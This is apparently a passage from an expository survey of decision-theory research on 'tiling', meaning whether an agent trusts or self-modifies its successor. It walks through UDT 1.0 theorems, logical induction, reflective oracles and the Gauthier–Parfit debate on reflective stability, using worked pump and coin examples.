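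The agent that presses red violates this assumption. Pressing green twice is a better policy than pressing red twice, but a single green press looks worse to the agent than a single red one.

Theorem 2 states that UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action if both Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination hold. Suppose for contradiction that at some decision point the agent strictly prefers installing a patch to every action that leaves its code unchanged. Its actual policy then includes installing the patch. By Policy Fairness, the effective version of that policy is just as good overall. By Policy Coordination, the action that the effective version recommends at that point must look at least as good as installing the patch. But that action is to pretend to install the patch while leaving the code unchanged, which contradicts the assumption that the agent strictly prefers the patch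 to every such action.

The proof is valid, but the agent in it does not reason about why its successor deserves trust. Demski and colleagues object that trust here comes from "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good", which is a fair criticism of the theorem as an account of trust. The only reason the pump agent could give for leaving tomorrow's agent in charge is that its decisions never interfere with each other. The theorem would be more informative if the agent started from a description of how its successor chooses and deduced that editing the successor would bring no benefit.

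### Trust based on knowing one's own decision procedure

Theorem 3 has an argument of this kind. It needs five assumptions, which an example makes easier to follow. Suppose tonight the pump agent can either clean the filters or sit at its console, and tomorrow's agent will run either pump one or pump two. The table shows on how many of the next 100 days tonight's agent expects the reservoir to be full, for each combination of actions.

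| Tonight | Pump one tomorrow | Pump two tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Sit at the console and change nothing | 88 | 94 |
| Clean the filters | 91 | 97 |

If it sits at the console, the agent can also install a patch that forces tomorrow's agent to run pump one.

Limited Self-Modification requires such a patch to overwrite exactly one policy-point, which can't be the one that tells the agent to install the patch. The action the patch forces can't be another self-modification, so no patch can start a chain of patches.

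Fine-Grained Fairness applies fairness to a single edit. Installing the patch must have the same expected utility as pretending to install it when tomorrow's agent would run pump one anyway. The patch in the example is therefore worth 88 days.

Faith in Joint Argmax is an assumption about the best combination of the two actions, which here is cleaning the filters tonight and running pump two tomorrow, worth 97. ("Argmax" means the option with the highest value.) Suppose the agent describes tomorrow's action only as whichever one belongs to the best combination, without specifying which action that is. The assumption is that tonight's best action is then worth at least 97 to the agent.

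Action Coordination connects the best combination of actions to how UDT 1.0 chooses. It requires the agent to be certain that the action that looks best for tomorrow on its own is also tomorrow's action in the best combination that leaves the code unchanged tonight.

Finally, Knowledge of Decision Procedure means that the agent is certain it follows UDT 1.0. It knows that tomorrow's agent will take whichever action looks best by that rule, but it doesn't have to know which action that is.

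With these assumptions, we can go step by step from the value of the patch to the value of leaving the code alone. In the table, "tonight's best action" means the best action that isn't a self-modification.

| What tonight's agent evaluates | Value in days | Reason for the step |
|---|---|---|
| Installing the patch that forces pump one | 88 | |
| Pretending to install it, given that tomorrow's agent runs pump one | 88 | Fine-Grained Fairness |
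| Tonight's best action, given that tomorrow's agent runs pump one | 91 | Pretending is only one of the actions available tonight |
| The best combination of actions | 97 | Pump one is only one of the actions available tomorrow |
| Tonight's best action, given that tomorrow's action belongs to the best combination | At least 97 | Faith in Joint Argmax |
| Tonight's best action, given that tomorrow's action is the one that looks best on its own | The same | Action Coordination |
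| Tonight's best action, with no condition on tomorrow | The same | Knowledge of Decision Procedure |

The value never falls from one line to the next, so the patch can't be better than leaving the code alone. A patch that forces pump two would start at 94 and lead to the same conclusion. The proof works for every permitted edit because it doesn't depend on which action the edit forces.

In the last three lines, the agent refers to tomorrow's action only by description and never has to name pump two. Demski and colleagues therefore count the theorem as Vingean. The agent reasons about its own decision procedure, concludes that the resulting actions will be good enough, and so sees no reason to change them.

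The theorem still assumes that the agent has no serious trouble coordinating with itself. This assumption, Action Coordination, fails in the button problem with r at 0.8, where the best combination is two green presses but red looks best when the second press is considered on its own. The theorem improves on Theorem 2 because the assumption is now only one step in an argument that also uses the agent's knowledge of how it chooses.

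Action Coordination is also where it matters that the agent is updateless. A similar theorem for EDT would have to exclude counterfactual mugging by assumption, because an EDT agent's beliefs before and after the toss favour different answers to Omega. A UDT 1.0 agent uses the same prior for both calculations, and both favour paying, so the theorem can cover this case. The decision theory therefore helps establish trust, but Theorem 3 also needs the assumptions about edits and self-knowledge.

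An earlier version of the theorem, which Demski and colleagues give in an appendix, requires the best action for tomorrow to be the same whatever the agent does tonight. With this stricter condition, the proof shows that an edit is never better than merely pretending to make it, whereas Theorem 3 shows only that an edit is never better than the best harmless action. The pump example satisfies the stricter condition because pump two is better in both rows. If running pump one after an evening at the console gave 95 days instead of 88, the stricter condition would fail, but Action Coordination could still hold if the agent expected to clean the filters.

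### Edits that change more than one entry

Demski and colleagues acknowledge that the limits on self-modification are severe. Theorem 2 applies to edits of any size, but Theorem 3 covers only edits that overwrite a single policy-point. Replacing a decision theory normally changes many policy-points at once.

This matters because several changes may be worthwhile together even if none is worthwhile alone. Suppose the experimenter asks for three presses, and pays $10 for three greens, $5 for three reds and nothing for any mixture. A UDT 1.0 agent that is sure its other two presses will be red will press red and expect $5. An edit that turned one of the other presses green wouldn't help the agent, because the remaining press would still be red. But an edit that turned both of them green would let the agent earn $10 by pressing green too. The agent therefore has no reason to make any edit that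 Theorem 3 covers, but would still choose to replace UDT 1.0 with UDT 1.1.

Demski and colleagues think it should be possible to allow much larger edits, but they expect the most realistic theorems to keep some limits, especially for agents that learn. An agent can learn from experience whether a temporary change was a good idea, but it can never finish evaluating a change that affects its behaviour for ever, because some of the consequences will always lie in the future.

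### Knowing how good an unknown choice will be

Faith in Joint Argmax is also a strong assumption. It requires that when the agent knows only that it will choose the best option, it expects at least the value of the best combination, even though it may not know which combination that is. This is stronger than saying that the best option achieves the best value, which is true by definition. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is.

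Suppose the pump agent hasn't finished comparing the combinations. If it considers cleaning the filters tonight and running pump two tomorrow, it will value that plan at 97 days. But if it knows only that tomorrow's agent will pick whatever looks best, it will roughly guess that leaving its code alone is worth 92. It values installing a patch that forces pump two at 94, so it installs the patch. Tomorrow's agent would have run pump two anyway, so by its own detailed estimates, the agent loses 3 days by installing the patch instead of cleaning the filters.

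The agent distrusts its successor here because it underestimates how well the successor will choose. Ordinary agents will often make this error about more capable successors. The assumption rules it out by requiring estimates as good as those of an agent that already knew the answer, so Demski and colleagues describe the assumption as almost a violation of the Vingean principle. The assumption does permit overestimates, so an agent that expected 99 days from its successor would satisfy it. The theorem can therefore apply to an agent that trusts its successor because it is overconfident.

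Ed, a doctoral student in mathematics, shows in *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a note on a personal website, that small errors do only limited damage to the argument. If the agent's estimate falls short of the best combination by at most ε, the agent may prefer an edit to leaving its code alone, but by no more than ε. The error does not grow because the proof of Theorem 3 uses Faith in Joint Argmax only once, and the two later steps are exact equalities. In the example, the estimate falls short by 5 days and the agent prefers the patch by 2. To cover every edit the agent might consider, ε must be the largest shortfall over all the relevant pairs of observations.

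Replacing the exact assumption with an approximate one makes the theorem more useful, but we still need a reason to expect the errors to be small. The agent also must assign probabilities to statements about its own expected values, and those values depend on further expectations about itself. Demski and colleagues point out that the method Christiano and others developed for such self-referential probabilities could avoid contradictions, though no real computer could run it. They regard both difficulties as part of the wider problem of computational uncertainty.

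### Editing now and deciding later

Fine-Grained Fairness may fail even if the environment never rewards or punishes agents for how they think. The condition compares tonight's agent forcing tomorrow's agent to take an action with tomorrow's agent choosing that action itself. UDT as defined here treats an agent's choices as evidence, and tonight's choice to force the action may be evidence of different things than tomorrow's choice to take it.

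Suppose a company has built similar pump agents for two neighbouring reservoirs. Tonight both agents will hand over to far more capable successors, which will play the same Prisoner's Dilemma as before. Each successor gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each current agent can install a patch that makes its successor cooperate, and each expects the other agent's successor to defect if that successor isn't patched.

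Because tonight's agents think alike, each believes that if it installs the patch, there is a 90% chance the other will too, and that if it doesn't, there is a 10% chance the other will. The successors think quite differently from the agents that built them, so once tonight's agent has left its own successor unpatched, the successor's choice gives no further evidence about what the other side did.

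| Tonight's choice and tomorrow's action | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Install the patch, so the successor cooperates | 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 |
| Leave the code alone, and the successor cooperates | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 |
| Leave the code alone, and the successor defects | 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2 |

Fine-Grained Fairness requires the first two values to be equal, since the successor cooperates in both cases. These values differ greatly, so the theorem doesn't apply, and a UDT 1.0 agent will install the patch. Policy Fairness fails for the same reason. Both assumptions concern expected values under the agent's own prior, so they restrict what the agent believes about its choices as well as how the environment responds to them.

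The difference could be much larger if people build an AI system that later becomes far more intelligent than them. A person's decision about how to program it would probably correlate mostly with the decisions of other people, and perhaps of other evolved species. If the system made the decision a thousand years later, with vastly more computing power, its choice would probably correlate mostly with those of other superintelligent systems. An assumption that the two decisions are equally good evidence of everything else would be surprising if true.

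Demski replies that every proof of tiling needs assumptions, so the useful question is when a theory tiles. He regards editing now and deciding later as different ways for the agent to arrive at its policy, and he holds that a fair problem should not depend on that difference. He therefore thinks counterexamples of this kind barely undermine the idea behind UDT. He treats the theorems as sanity checks that show a theory behaves sensibly in easier cases. Outside those cases, he would be satisfied if UDT chose its successor in a reasonable way, even if that meant changing UDT. He also thinks it quite plausible that UDT needs a more general replacement, though he expects the replacement to need a similar assumption.

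By that standard, the pump agent does well enough. Given its beliefs, installing the patch raises its expected payoff from 1.2 to 1.8, so it would be strange to call the decision a mistake. But the objection does limit what we can conclude about trust from Theorem 3. Fine-Grained Fairness is most plausible when tomorrow's agent thinks much as tonight's does. It becomes less plausible as the successor grows more capable and its reasoning less familiar, and those successors are the hardest to trust under the Vingean principle.

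### When any action might disturb the agent

All of these theorems depend on a sharp distinction between self-modifying actions and other actions. They assume that a patch always works and has known effects, and that cleaning the filters never changes the code. Demski and colleagues were already uneasy about requiring every modification to be certain to succeed. The distinction is artificial for an agent that is part of its environment, because starting a large pump might cause a power surge that corrupts the agent's memory, and installing a patch might fail.

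Demski removes the distinction in a follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, written for the 2025 ILIAD conference on AI alignment. The agent now assigns every action some probability of disrupting its own computation. That probability might be very small for starting the pump and high for rewriting the code, but both are actions of the same kind. He describes the paper as an incremental improvement on *Understanding Trust*.

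The title refers to a suggestion by Scott Garrabrant. In notes posted online (abramdemski, 2025), Demski recalls that after he gave a talk on his tiling results, Garrabrant became excited about improving the theorems by letting instances of UDT communicate. Demski's first informal sketch of a proof was wrong, and he discarded several drafts of a formal version.

The button problem suggests why communication might help. Suppose the agent can leave a note at its first press recording which button it chose, and the note will survive the erasure of its memory. If the note says "green", pressing green again earns $10 and pressing red earns nothing, so the second press will be green. An agent that understands this at the first press can press green, leave the note and expect the full $10. It no longer needs to pay for an edit, because its successor will choose correctly after reading the note.

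## Trust between agents with limited computing power

The note in the button problem helps because the right second press is obvious to anyone who reads it. But successors often face questions that take a long calculation to answer. Suppose tomorrow's pump agent must pick one of a million pumping schedules, and testing each one takes an hour of simulation. By morning the agent will have every gauge reading it needs, but it won't have time to work out most of what follows from them.

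Standard expected utility theory ignores this difficulty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) distinguishes two ways of being unsure what a computer will output. You may not know the input, perhaps because it depends on a coin toss you didn't see. Or you may know the input and the program but not have had time to work out the result. Ordinary probability theory handles only the first case. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, so a perfect Bayesian has to be as sure of the digit as of the sum.

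An agent that can't calculate everything has trouble both choosing well and judging a successor, because both require probabilities for the results of calculations that nobody has finished. For example, the agent may have to decide which schedule is best, or how good a schedule its successor will choose. The unfinished calculations include the ones that the agent and its successor will use to make their choices.

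### Probabilities about one's own probabilities

An agent that reasons about its own choices must assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, and some of these statements are paradoxical, such as "I give this statement a probability below one half". If the agent gives this statement a probability of 0.4, the statement is true, and an agent that knows its own probabilities should be certain of it. If the agent gives it 0.6, the statement is false, and the agent should give it zero.

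In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and others showed that an agent can avoid the contradiction if its knowledge of its own probabilities is slightly imprecise. They proved that a coherent set of probabilities can cover every statement in a language, including statements about those same probabilities. In this set, whenever the probability of φ lies strictly between a and b, the statement "the probability of φ lies between a and b" has probability 1. An agent with such beliefs knows its own probabilities to within any margin, however small, but not exactly. It gives the paradoxical statement a probability of exactly one half but can't tell whether that probability is slightly below one half. No computer could calculate these probabilities.

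*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) applies a similar idea to programs that predict each other. In the game Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If each player is a program that simulates the other before choosing, neither simulation ever finishes.

A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle itself. Given a program and a number p, it answers whether the program outputs 1 with a probability above p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, which avoids paradoxes. For example, a program might ask whether it is more likely than not to output 1, then do the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, so a random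 answer is allowed. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle can answer every question of this kind about programs that halt.

A CDT agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions with a single question. Let u₁ and u₀ be the utilities of actions 1 and 0, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent asks whether a program that outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2 does so more than half the time. If u₁ is 0.7 and u₀ is 0.4, the probability is 0.65, so the oracle answers yes and the agent takes action 1. When several such agents meet, they play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. In Matching Pennies, each player plays heads half the time.

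An agent with this oracle could also vet a successor. It could describe two programs, one that runs tomorrow's agent unedited and one that runs it with a patch, and ask which leads to higher utility. The answer would be correct, but the agent would in effect be relying on a prediction of what its successor would do. This is trust by foresight, which the Vingean principle rules out for a successor that reasons better than its builder.

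A real agent also could not consult such an oracle directly. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) notes that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means that a program can make a series of guesses that eventually settle on the oracle's answer, but with no signal of when they have done so. The paper also describes the assumption that all players use the same oracle as hard to justify.

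### A market in logical statements

Logical induction needs no oracle and allows an agent's early beliefs to be wrong. Garrabrant and colleagues treat the agent's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents stands for a probability of 75%. Meanwhile, a slow process, such as a search through all proofs in PA, keeps adding to a list of proved statements.

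Traders choose what to buy and sell each day based on the prices. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to work out its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. To value a trader's holdings, Garrabrant and colleagues consider every assignment of truth values that fits what the slow process has listed so far. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains are unlimited while its possible losses stay within a fixed limit. For example, if the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share a day and gain 50 cents on each once the proof had appeared. A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader can exploit.

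Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer can run such a market. Their algorithm combines more and more traders into one, scaling down their orders so that none can exceed its budget. It then looks for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most $1/2ⁿ on day n, whatever turns out to be true, so its total gain stays below $1. Such prices exist because each trader's orders must change continuously with prices. If a trader buys a share at 40 cents and sells it at 60, there is some price in between at which it does neither.

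If an agent's beliefs miss a pattern that an efficient trader can detect, the trader can make money from it. Suppose an efficient program generates true statements that have very long proofs. The inductor will eventually assign the nth statement a probability close to 1 by day n, even if the proof won't appear for centuries. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Ramanujan's unproved claims after checking enough earlier ones. If nobody can efficiently predict the digits of π, the inductor will settle on a probability of about 10% that a distant digit is a 7.

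An inductor can also learn to trust a proof system by induction, so it can get around the Löbian obstacle in a way that proof-based agents can't. For any computable function f, it learns by day n to be nearly certain that no proof in PA of f(n) symbols or fewer leads to a contradiction. It does the same for stronger consistent systems, so it doesn't need a false belief about set theory, unlike the agents that had to believe ZF inconsistent. It never becomes certain that PA is consistent for proofs of every length.

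### Trusting a later opinion

A logical inductor also trusts its own later beliefs. Let φ₁, φ₂ and so on be statements that an efficient program can list, and let Pₙ(φₙ) be the price of φₙ on day n. Let Eₙ be an expected value calculated from day n's prices. Let f(n) be any day after n, as long as the function f isn't too hard to compute. Let the thresholds pₙ be probabilities that an efficient program can calculate from the market's prices.

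Now let wₙ measure whether the later price will be above the threshold. It is 0 if the price on day f(n) is pₙ or less, and 1 if that price is more than pₙ + δₙ. In between, it rises in a straight line. The margins δₙ are positive and easy to compute. Let 1(φₙ) be 1 if φₙ is true and 0 otherwise. The self-trust theorem is

Eₙ(1(φₙ) × wₙ) ≳ pₙ × Eₙ(wₙ),

where ≳ means that the left side may fall short of the right, but only by an amount that shrinks to zero as n grows.

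For example, let φₙ be "the nth schedule keeps the reservoir full" and let pₙ be 0.95. Suppose that tonight the inductor assigns φₙ a probability of 0.3, and assigns a 20% chance to being clearly more than 95% confident in φₙ by day f(n). The right side is then 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19. Ignoring the shrinking error, the inductor must therefore assign a probability of at least 0.19 to becoming that confident and φₙ being true. Dividing by 0.2 shows that its probability tonight for φₙ, given that it will become that confident, is at least 0.95.

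This is very close to Total Trust, the principle that Dorst and colleagues proved equivalent to preferring to let an expert decide. But the inductor satisfies it only in the limit, and the error matters more when the supposition is unlikely. If the error is still 0.01, the guarantee in the example falls from 95% to 0.18/0.2, or 90%. If there were a 1% chance of becoming so confident, an error of 0.01 would leave no guarantee. The theorem also doesn't give a date by which the error will be small.

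wₙ rises gradually because an inductor shouldn't always defer to its later self. Let φₙ be the statement "on day f(n), my probability for this statement will be below one half". If the inductor supposes that its later probability will be exactly one half, then φₙ is false, and the inductor gives it a probability near zero. If it supposes only that the later probability will be extremely close to one half, it gives φₙ a probability of roughly one half. The inductor can therefore foresee its later self's mistakes about paradoxes while still trusting it about reservoirs.

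An agent can trust its successor's beliefs without trusting its actions. A CDT agent that expects the predictor to read its code at dawn may agree with everything its successor will believe about the two boxes and still install the one-boxing patch. The successor may also spend its time on the wrong questions. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that their algorithm has no way of choosing which questions to work on, so it might spend the morning computing digits of π instead of working out whether the reservoir will overflow.

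To choose, an agent also needs beliefs about actions it won't take, and errors in those beliefs may never be corrected. If tomorrow's agent wrongly expects pump two to explode, it will never run pump two, so a trader who knows better will never profit from betting against that expectation. The self-trust theorem covers only later stages of the same inductor, so trusting a different inductor would need a separate argument.

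### A restricted tiling theorem

Sam Eisenstat's tiling result, which appeared in 2018, concerns agents that act on a logical inductor's beliefs. Each day the agent takes action 0 or action 1. Its utility is a computable function of the whole infinite sequence of actions, and a long enough run of early actions determines the utility to within any margin. The agent compares two sequences, each made up of its actual past actions, a 0 or a 1 for today, and then whatever it will go on to choose. It takes action 0 if the inductor expects more utility from the sequence with a 0 for today, and action 1 otherwise.

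Later choices matter less and less in this model. If each day counts half as much as the one before, everything after day 20 makes up less than a millionth of the total, which would be too small to distinguish from the inductor's errors. Eisenstat's result therefore rescales the utility each day to keep the stakes of that day's choice large enough to detect.

Let B be any efficient algorithm that produces a list of actions, and let k be a fixed number of days. By the theorem, the rescaled gain the agent expects from letting B choose for k days tends to zero or becomes negative, so in the long run the agent sees no benefit in handing control to B. The main condition is that the agent's estimate for "whatever I do" approaches its estimate for the particular action it will take. This must hold even if B had chosen the last few actions, and the difference between the two estimates must shrink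 at a rate with an efficiently computable bound.

The proof first compares the agent with B on a single day. The agent picks whichever action looks better, so it expects to do at least as well as B would. An inductor's present expectations also approach its forecast of its later expectations, so today's agent can also expect tomorrow's agent to do at least as well as B. The proof repeats this step k times.

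The argument works only if the agent can write out B's actions explicitly, so B can't depend on the inductor's future prices or on an environment that takes a lot of computation to simulate. This restriction is severe, because the theorem then shows only that the agent prefers itself to algorithms it can simulate in advance. It doesn't establish whether the agent would hand over control to a rival that reasons as well as it does.

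The treatment of utility also excludes the problems that divide decision theories. Because utility depends only on the list of actions, the agent can work out what any other list would have earned, and it learns to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Replacing these calculations with conditional probabilities, as EDT does, can magnify small errors. If the agent chooses between two actions each day for ten days, and all lists of actions are equally likely, each list has a probability of 1 in 1,024. Dividing by that probability turns an error of 0.001 into an error of about 1, the size of the whole utility scale.

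Gaps in memory and experience are also obstacles to trust. The traders need a record of past actions, because without one they may be unable to tell which of the statements they could bet on describe the agent's actual situation. The later agent's opinion is no longer a reliable guide if that agent will have forgotten something today's agent knows. And an agent that never makes a particular change to its code can't learn from experience what that change would do.

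The number of days k has to stay fixed because each extra day adds another approximation, and the approximations are not guaranteed to become accurate together. Similarly, a swimmer might be sure of reaching a distant island if she keeps swimming, yet stay on the beach because at each stroke there is a small chance she will stop. If the island is also moving away, each day adds more strokes at which she might stop.

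### An attempt at a general theorem

The post *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, also from 2018, avoids long chains of approximations by looking only one step ahead. Its agent chooses an action and a successor program together. An expected-utility maximiser will always choose another as its successor if the following assumptions hold exactly at every step and the agent breaks ties in favour of its own way of choosing:

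- The agent values "whatever I do" exactly as highly as the particular thing it will do.
- The environment is fair, so learning which kind of agent chose an action doesn't change the action's value.
- The agent can work out what any rival program would do next.
- Its expectations on a supposition match what it expects its later self to expect on the same supposition.

A CDT agent can fail the first assumption. Suppose it plays Matching Pennies against a predictor that always beats it. After each loss it sees that the other side of the coin would have won, so it ends up valuing heads and tails at 0.5 each. But it has also learned that it always loses, so it values "whatever I do" at 0. An EDT agent values all three at 0. The agent's decision theory therefore matters to this argument even before a successor is involved.

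The third assumption is unrelated to decision theory. Suppose a fair environment rewards anyone who performs a certain dance. The agent is almost sure of the steps, and another program knows them perfectly. If the agent can work out the program's next move, it can copy the move and keep control. If it can't, it has a good reason to hand over control, even though nobody is predicting it or punishing its way of thinking. An agent with limited computing power will often be unable to work out a better reasoner's next move.

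According to the post, the fourth assumption is false in general but plausible when the later agent is certain to know whether the supposition is true. In the comments, a reader objects that a logical inductor never becomes certain of a true statement that its axioms can't settle. The author replies that the proof needs the assumption only for statements that the agent settles by the time it acts, but later admits being less confident about it.

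Another problem is that an agent must sometimes explore, taking actions that look bad to learn what they do. Without exploration, the probabilities used in the proof are unreliable. The favourable results on logical induction apply only if the chance of trying an action shrinks slowly enough, for instance to one in n on day n. But suppose tomorrow's agent will take the best action, worth 97 days of a full reservoir, 99% of the time, and otherwise try one worth 88. Its expected value is 96.91 days, so tonight's agent would rather build a successor that always takes the best action. The proof therefore fails for agents that explore.

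The proof also needs exact equalities, which a logical inductor only approaches. Theorem 3, the result on UDT 1.0, has the same weakness in two steps. Each step replaces one description of the agent's choices with another and assumes the agent is certain that the two agree. The unreviewed note *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* shows that if the agent is only 99% sure they agree, whichever description it starts from, each replacement adds at most 2% of the utility scale, or 2 days out of 100, to an edit's apparent advantage. This bound follows from the rules of conditional probability, but it doesn't show that a real agent's doubts would be that small.

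### Why early beliefs are a poor basis for commitment

So far, thinking for longer has only improved an agent's judgement, so deferring to later beliefs makes sense. A UDT agent does almost the opposite and judges its policy by the beliefs it started with. This is reasonable if those beliefs sensibly summarise what could happen. But a logical inductor's beliefs on its first day can be almost anything, because it has had little time to compute. If it starts out 90% confident that a certain schedule is safe, a UDT agent that uses it might keep to that schedule even after calculating for a week and finding that the schedule floods the valley.

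Demski and colleagues want a version of UDT in which a bad starting point does little harm once the agent has better information. They illustrate this with a variant of counterfactual mugging in which the coin may be biased, with every possible bias equally likely. Omega tosses the coin several times as a demonstration, then once more for the actual bet. As before, Omega asks for $10 if this final toss lands heads and may pay $100 if it lands tails.

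Suppose first that Omega considers what the agent would have done after the same demonstration. If the demonstration makes the chance of heads h, a policy of paying is worth

(1 − h) × $100 − h × $10 = $100 − $110 × h.

This is positive if h is below 10/11, or about 91%. If every bias of the coin was equally likely beforehand, the chance that the eleventh toss lands heads is the number of heads in the first ten plus one, divided by twelve.

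| Demonstration of ten tosses | Chance that the final toss is heads | Value of a policy of paying | What UDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five heads | 6/12 | $45.00 | Pay |
| Nine heads | 10/12 | $8.33 | Pay |
| Ten heads | 11/12 | −$0.83 | Refuse |

UDT still calculates everything from the prior. But its answer after ten heads affects its payoff only in cases where the demonstration produced ten heads, so it gives the same answer as if it had updated on the demonstration. It pays because it remains updateless about the final toss.

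In the other version, Omega calculates the total probability that the agent would pay, across all possible demonstrations, and hands over the $100 with that probability. Before the demonstration, ten heads in a row has a probability of 1/11. Agreeing to pay in that case therefore raises the chance of receiving the $100 by 1/11 whenever the final toss is tails. Tails has a prior probability of one half, so this is worth about $4.55. The expected cost is 1/11 × 11/12 × $10, or about $0.83. UDT pays even after ten heads because its decision also affects its payoff in cases where the demonstration went differently.

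Demski and colleagues draw a general rule from this. UDT acts as if it had updated on an observation unless its response affects how well it does in cases where it observes something else, or how likely those cases are. They would like a week of calculation to work like the demonstration. An agent that found its favourite schedule to be dangerous would then abandon it, unless someone was rewarding the agent for what it would have done if the calculation had come out differently.

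### What counts as an observation

Applying this rule to calculation requires a list of what an agent might observe by thinking. Such a list is easy to write for gauge readings, but an hour of thought changes many probabilities at once and may not produce any single new fact. Demski and colleagues therefore treat the agent's entire set of beliefs as its observation, so a policy assigns an action to every possible set of beliefs.

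On any given day, however, a logical inductor assigns meaningful probabilities to only finitely many statements. A statement listing all of tomorrow's prices would be far longer than any of these. The inductor therefore has no useful probability for what it will observe tomorrow, and UDT needs such probabilities to compare policies.

Eisenstat proposed a repair called Bayesian logical induction in unpublished work that Demski and colleagues describe. It starts with an ordinary inductor and leaves the prices of shorter statements almost unchanged. No trader is betting on the very long statements, so their prices can be set without letting anyone exploit the market. Eisenstat sets those prices so that today's probabilities, conditional on tomorrow's prices being a certain list, match that list. Today's probabilities must also equal the average of tomorrow's possible lists, weighted by their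 probabilities.

Suppose the inductor assigns a 50% probability to a schedule being safe and expects tomorrow's price to be either 80 or 20 cents, with equal probability. If the price turns out to be 80 cents, the inductor raises its probability to 80% by ordinary conditioning, treating the result of a day's computation as an observation.

These requirements are too easy to meet. An inductor that was certain tomorrow's prices would be the same as today's would get the averages right, but it would have considered every actual change impossible. UDT also needs sensible estimates of what would happen if it responded to a given set of beliefs with a given action. Demski and colleagues suggest further conditions that might provide these estimates, such as requiring the expected values of two quantities to add up to the expected value of their sum, but they only conjecture that these conditions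 are enough. An earlier version of UDT for logical inductors, which Demski developed with Martín Soto, did not lead to a tiling theorem.

Another proposal, open-minded updatelessness, is for agents that may not have thought of every possibility when they made their commitments. Such an agent keeps a commitment when it learns which of the possibilities it foresaw has happened. When it thinks of a possibility it had missed, it asks what it would have committed to if it had known of that possibility from the start.

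For example, an agent that has heard only of Omega commits to paying, and it still pays after seeing the coin land heads. If it later thinks of No-mega, which rewards agents that would have refused, it reconsiders. It stops paying if it decides that it should have given No-mega a 40% chance from the beginning, which is above the threshold of about 31%, but it goes on paying if it decides on 10%.

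The agent must therefore work out what it would have believed at the start about a possibility it hadn't thought of, and its early beliefs may offer little guidance. It must also distinguish thinking of a new possibility from learning that an old one is true. It can do both at once, as when a long calculation shows that a schedule will flood the valley and the agent had never considered that it could.

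## Whether a decision theory should be rejected if it recommends its own replacement

A CDT agent that expects a predictor to read its code will replace CDT with a rule that recommends taking one box. So far we have treated this as a fact about when agents trust their successors, but some researchers also see it as evidence that CDT is wrong.

Their argument has three premises:

1. Choosing a decision theory is itself a decision, so a theory of rational choice should apply to it.
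2. In some situations, CDT recommends that an agent replace CDT with something else.
3. A correct theory of rational choice never recommends its own replacement.

It follows that CDT is not correct. The same argument works against EDT, with counterfactual mugging as the situation in the second premise.

The first premise is hard to deny, and the CDT agent that pays for the one-boxing patch illustrates the second. Most of the dispute is about the third, which says that a correct theory must be reflectively stable. Its supporters argue that an unstable theory is inconsistent by its own standard. For example, CDT recommends making sure tonight that tomorrow's agent takes one box, but when tomorrow comes it recommends taking both.

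A causal decision theorist can answer, as before, that these are two different choices with different effects. A contradiction requires a further principle: if it is rational to turn yourself into an agent that will do something, it is rational to do it when the time comes.

### Rational dispositions and rational acts

Philosophers were arguing about this principle in the 1980s. A story from Derek Parfit shows why it matters. In the version in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026), you are dying in a desert with no money on you. A driver who predicts people almost perfectly will take you to the city only if he expects you to pay him $1,000 when you get there. He can't force you to pay. If you are the kind of person who will pay, you live. But once you reach the cash machine, you are already safe, and paying only makes you $1,000 poorer.

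In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier held that if it is rational to acquire a disposition, it is also rational to act on it. His main example was a disposition to cooperate with people who are likely to cooperate in return. Other people can partly tell who has this disposition, so those who have it get opportunities that others miss. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where the opponent usually matches the agent's choice, agents that cooperate do better on average than those that defect. On Gauthier's view, this makes cooperating rational, even though defecting would give the agent a better outcome whatever the opponent does.

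Parfit had taken the opposite view in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagines that a robber threatens to kill his children unless he opens the safe. Parfit takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer influence him and the robber gains nothing by making them. Taking the drug is rational, but what he does under its influence is still irrational. Parfit called a theory self-effacing if it tells people to stop believing it, and he did not think this showed the theory to be false.

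Each view has an awkward consequence. If Gauthier's principle holds without exceptions, an agent that was right to threaten retaliation is also right to retaliate after the threat has failed, even though retaliating then harms everyone and prevents nothing. If Parfit is right, an agent may have excellent reasons never to consult the correct theory of rationality. That seems odd if a theory of rationality is supposed to guide choices, but less odd if it is only a standard for judging them.

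Parfit's position is at least coherent, so the third premise isn't obviously true. Anyone who wants to use self-modification as a test first has to defend something like Gauthier's principle.

### Environments that reward any change

The third premise is too strong as it stands, even for someone who accepts Gauthier's principle. Suppose an eccentric will pay $1,000,000 to any agent whose code contains the rule "always choose the option that comes first in the alphabet". CDT, EDT and UDT would all recommend installing the rule if the payment was worth more than the damage the rule would do, but nobody would conclude that choosing alphabetically is rational. An environment can reward an agent for turning itself into almost anything, so the argument would refute every theory that takes account of rewards.

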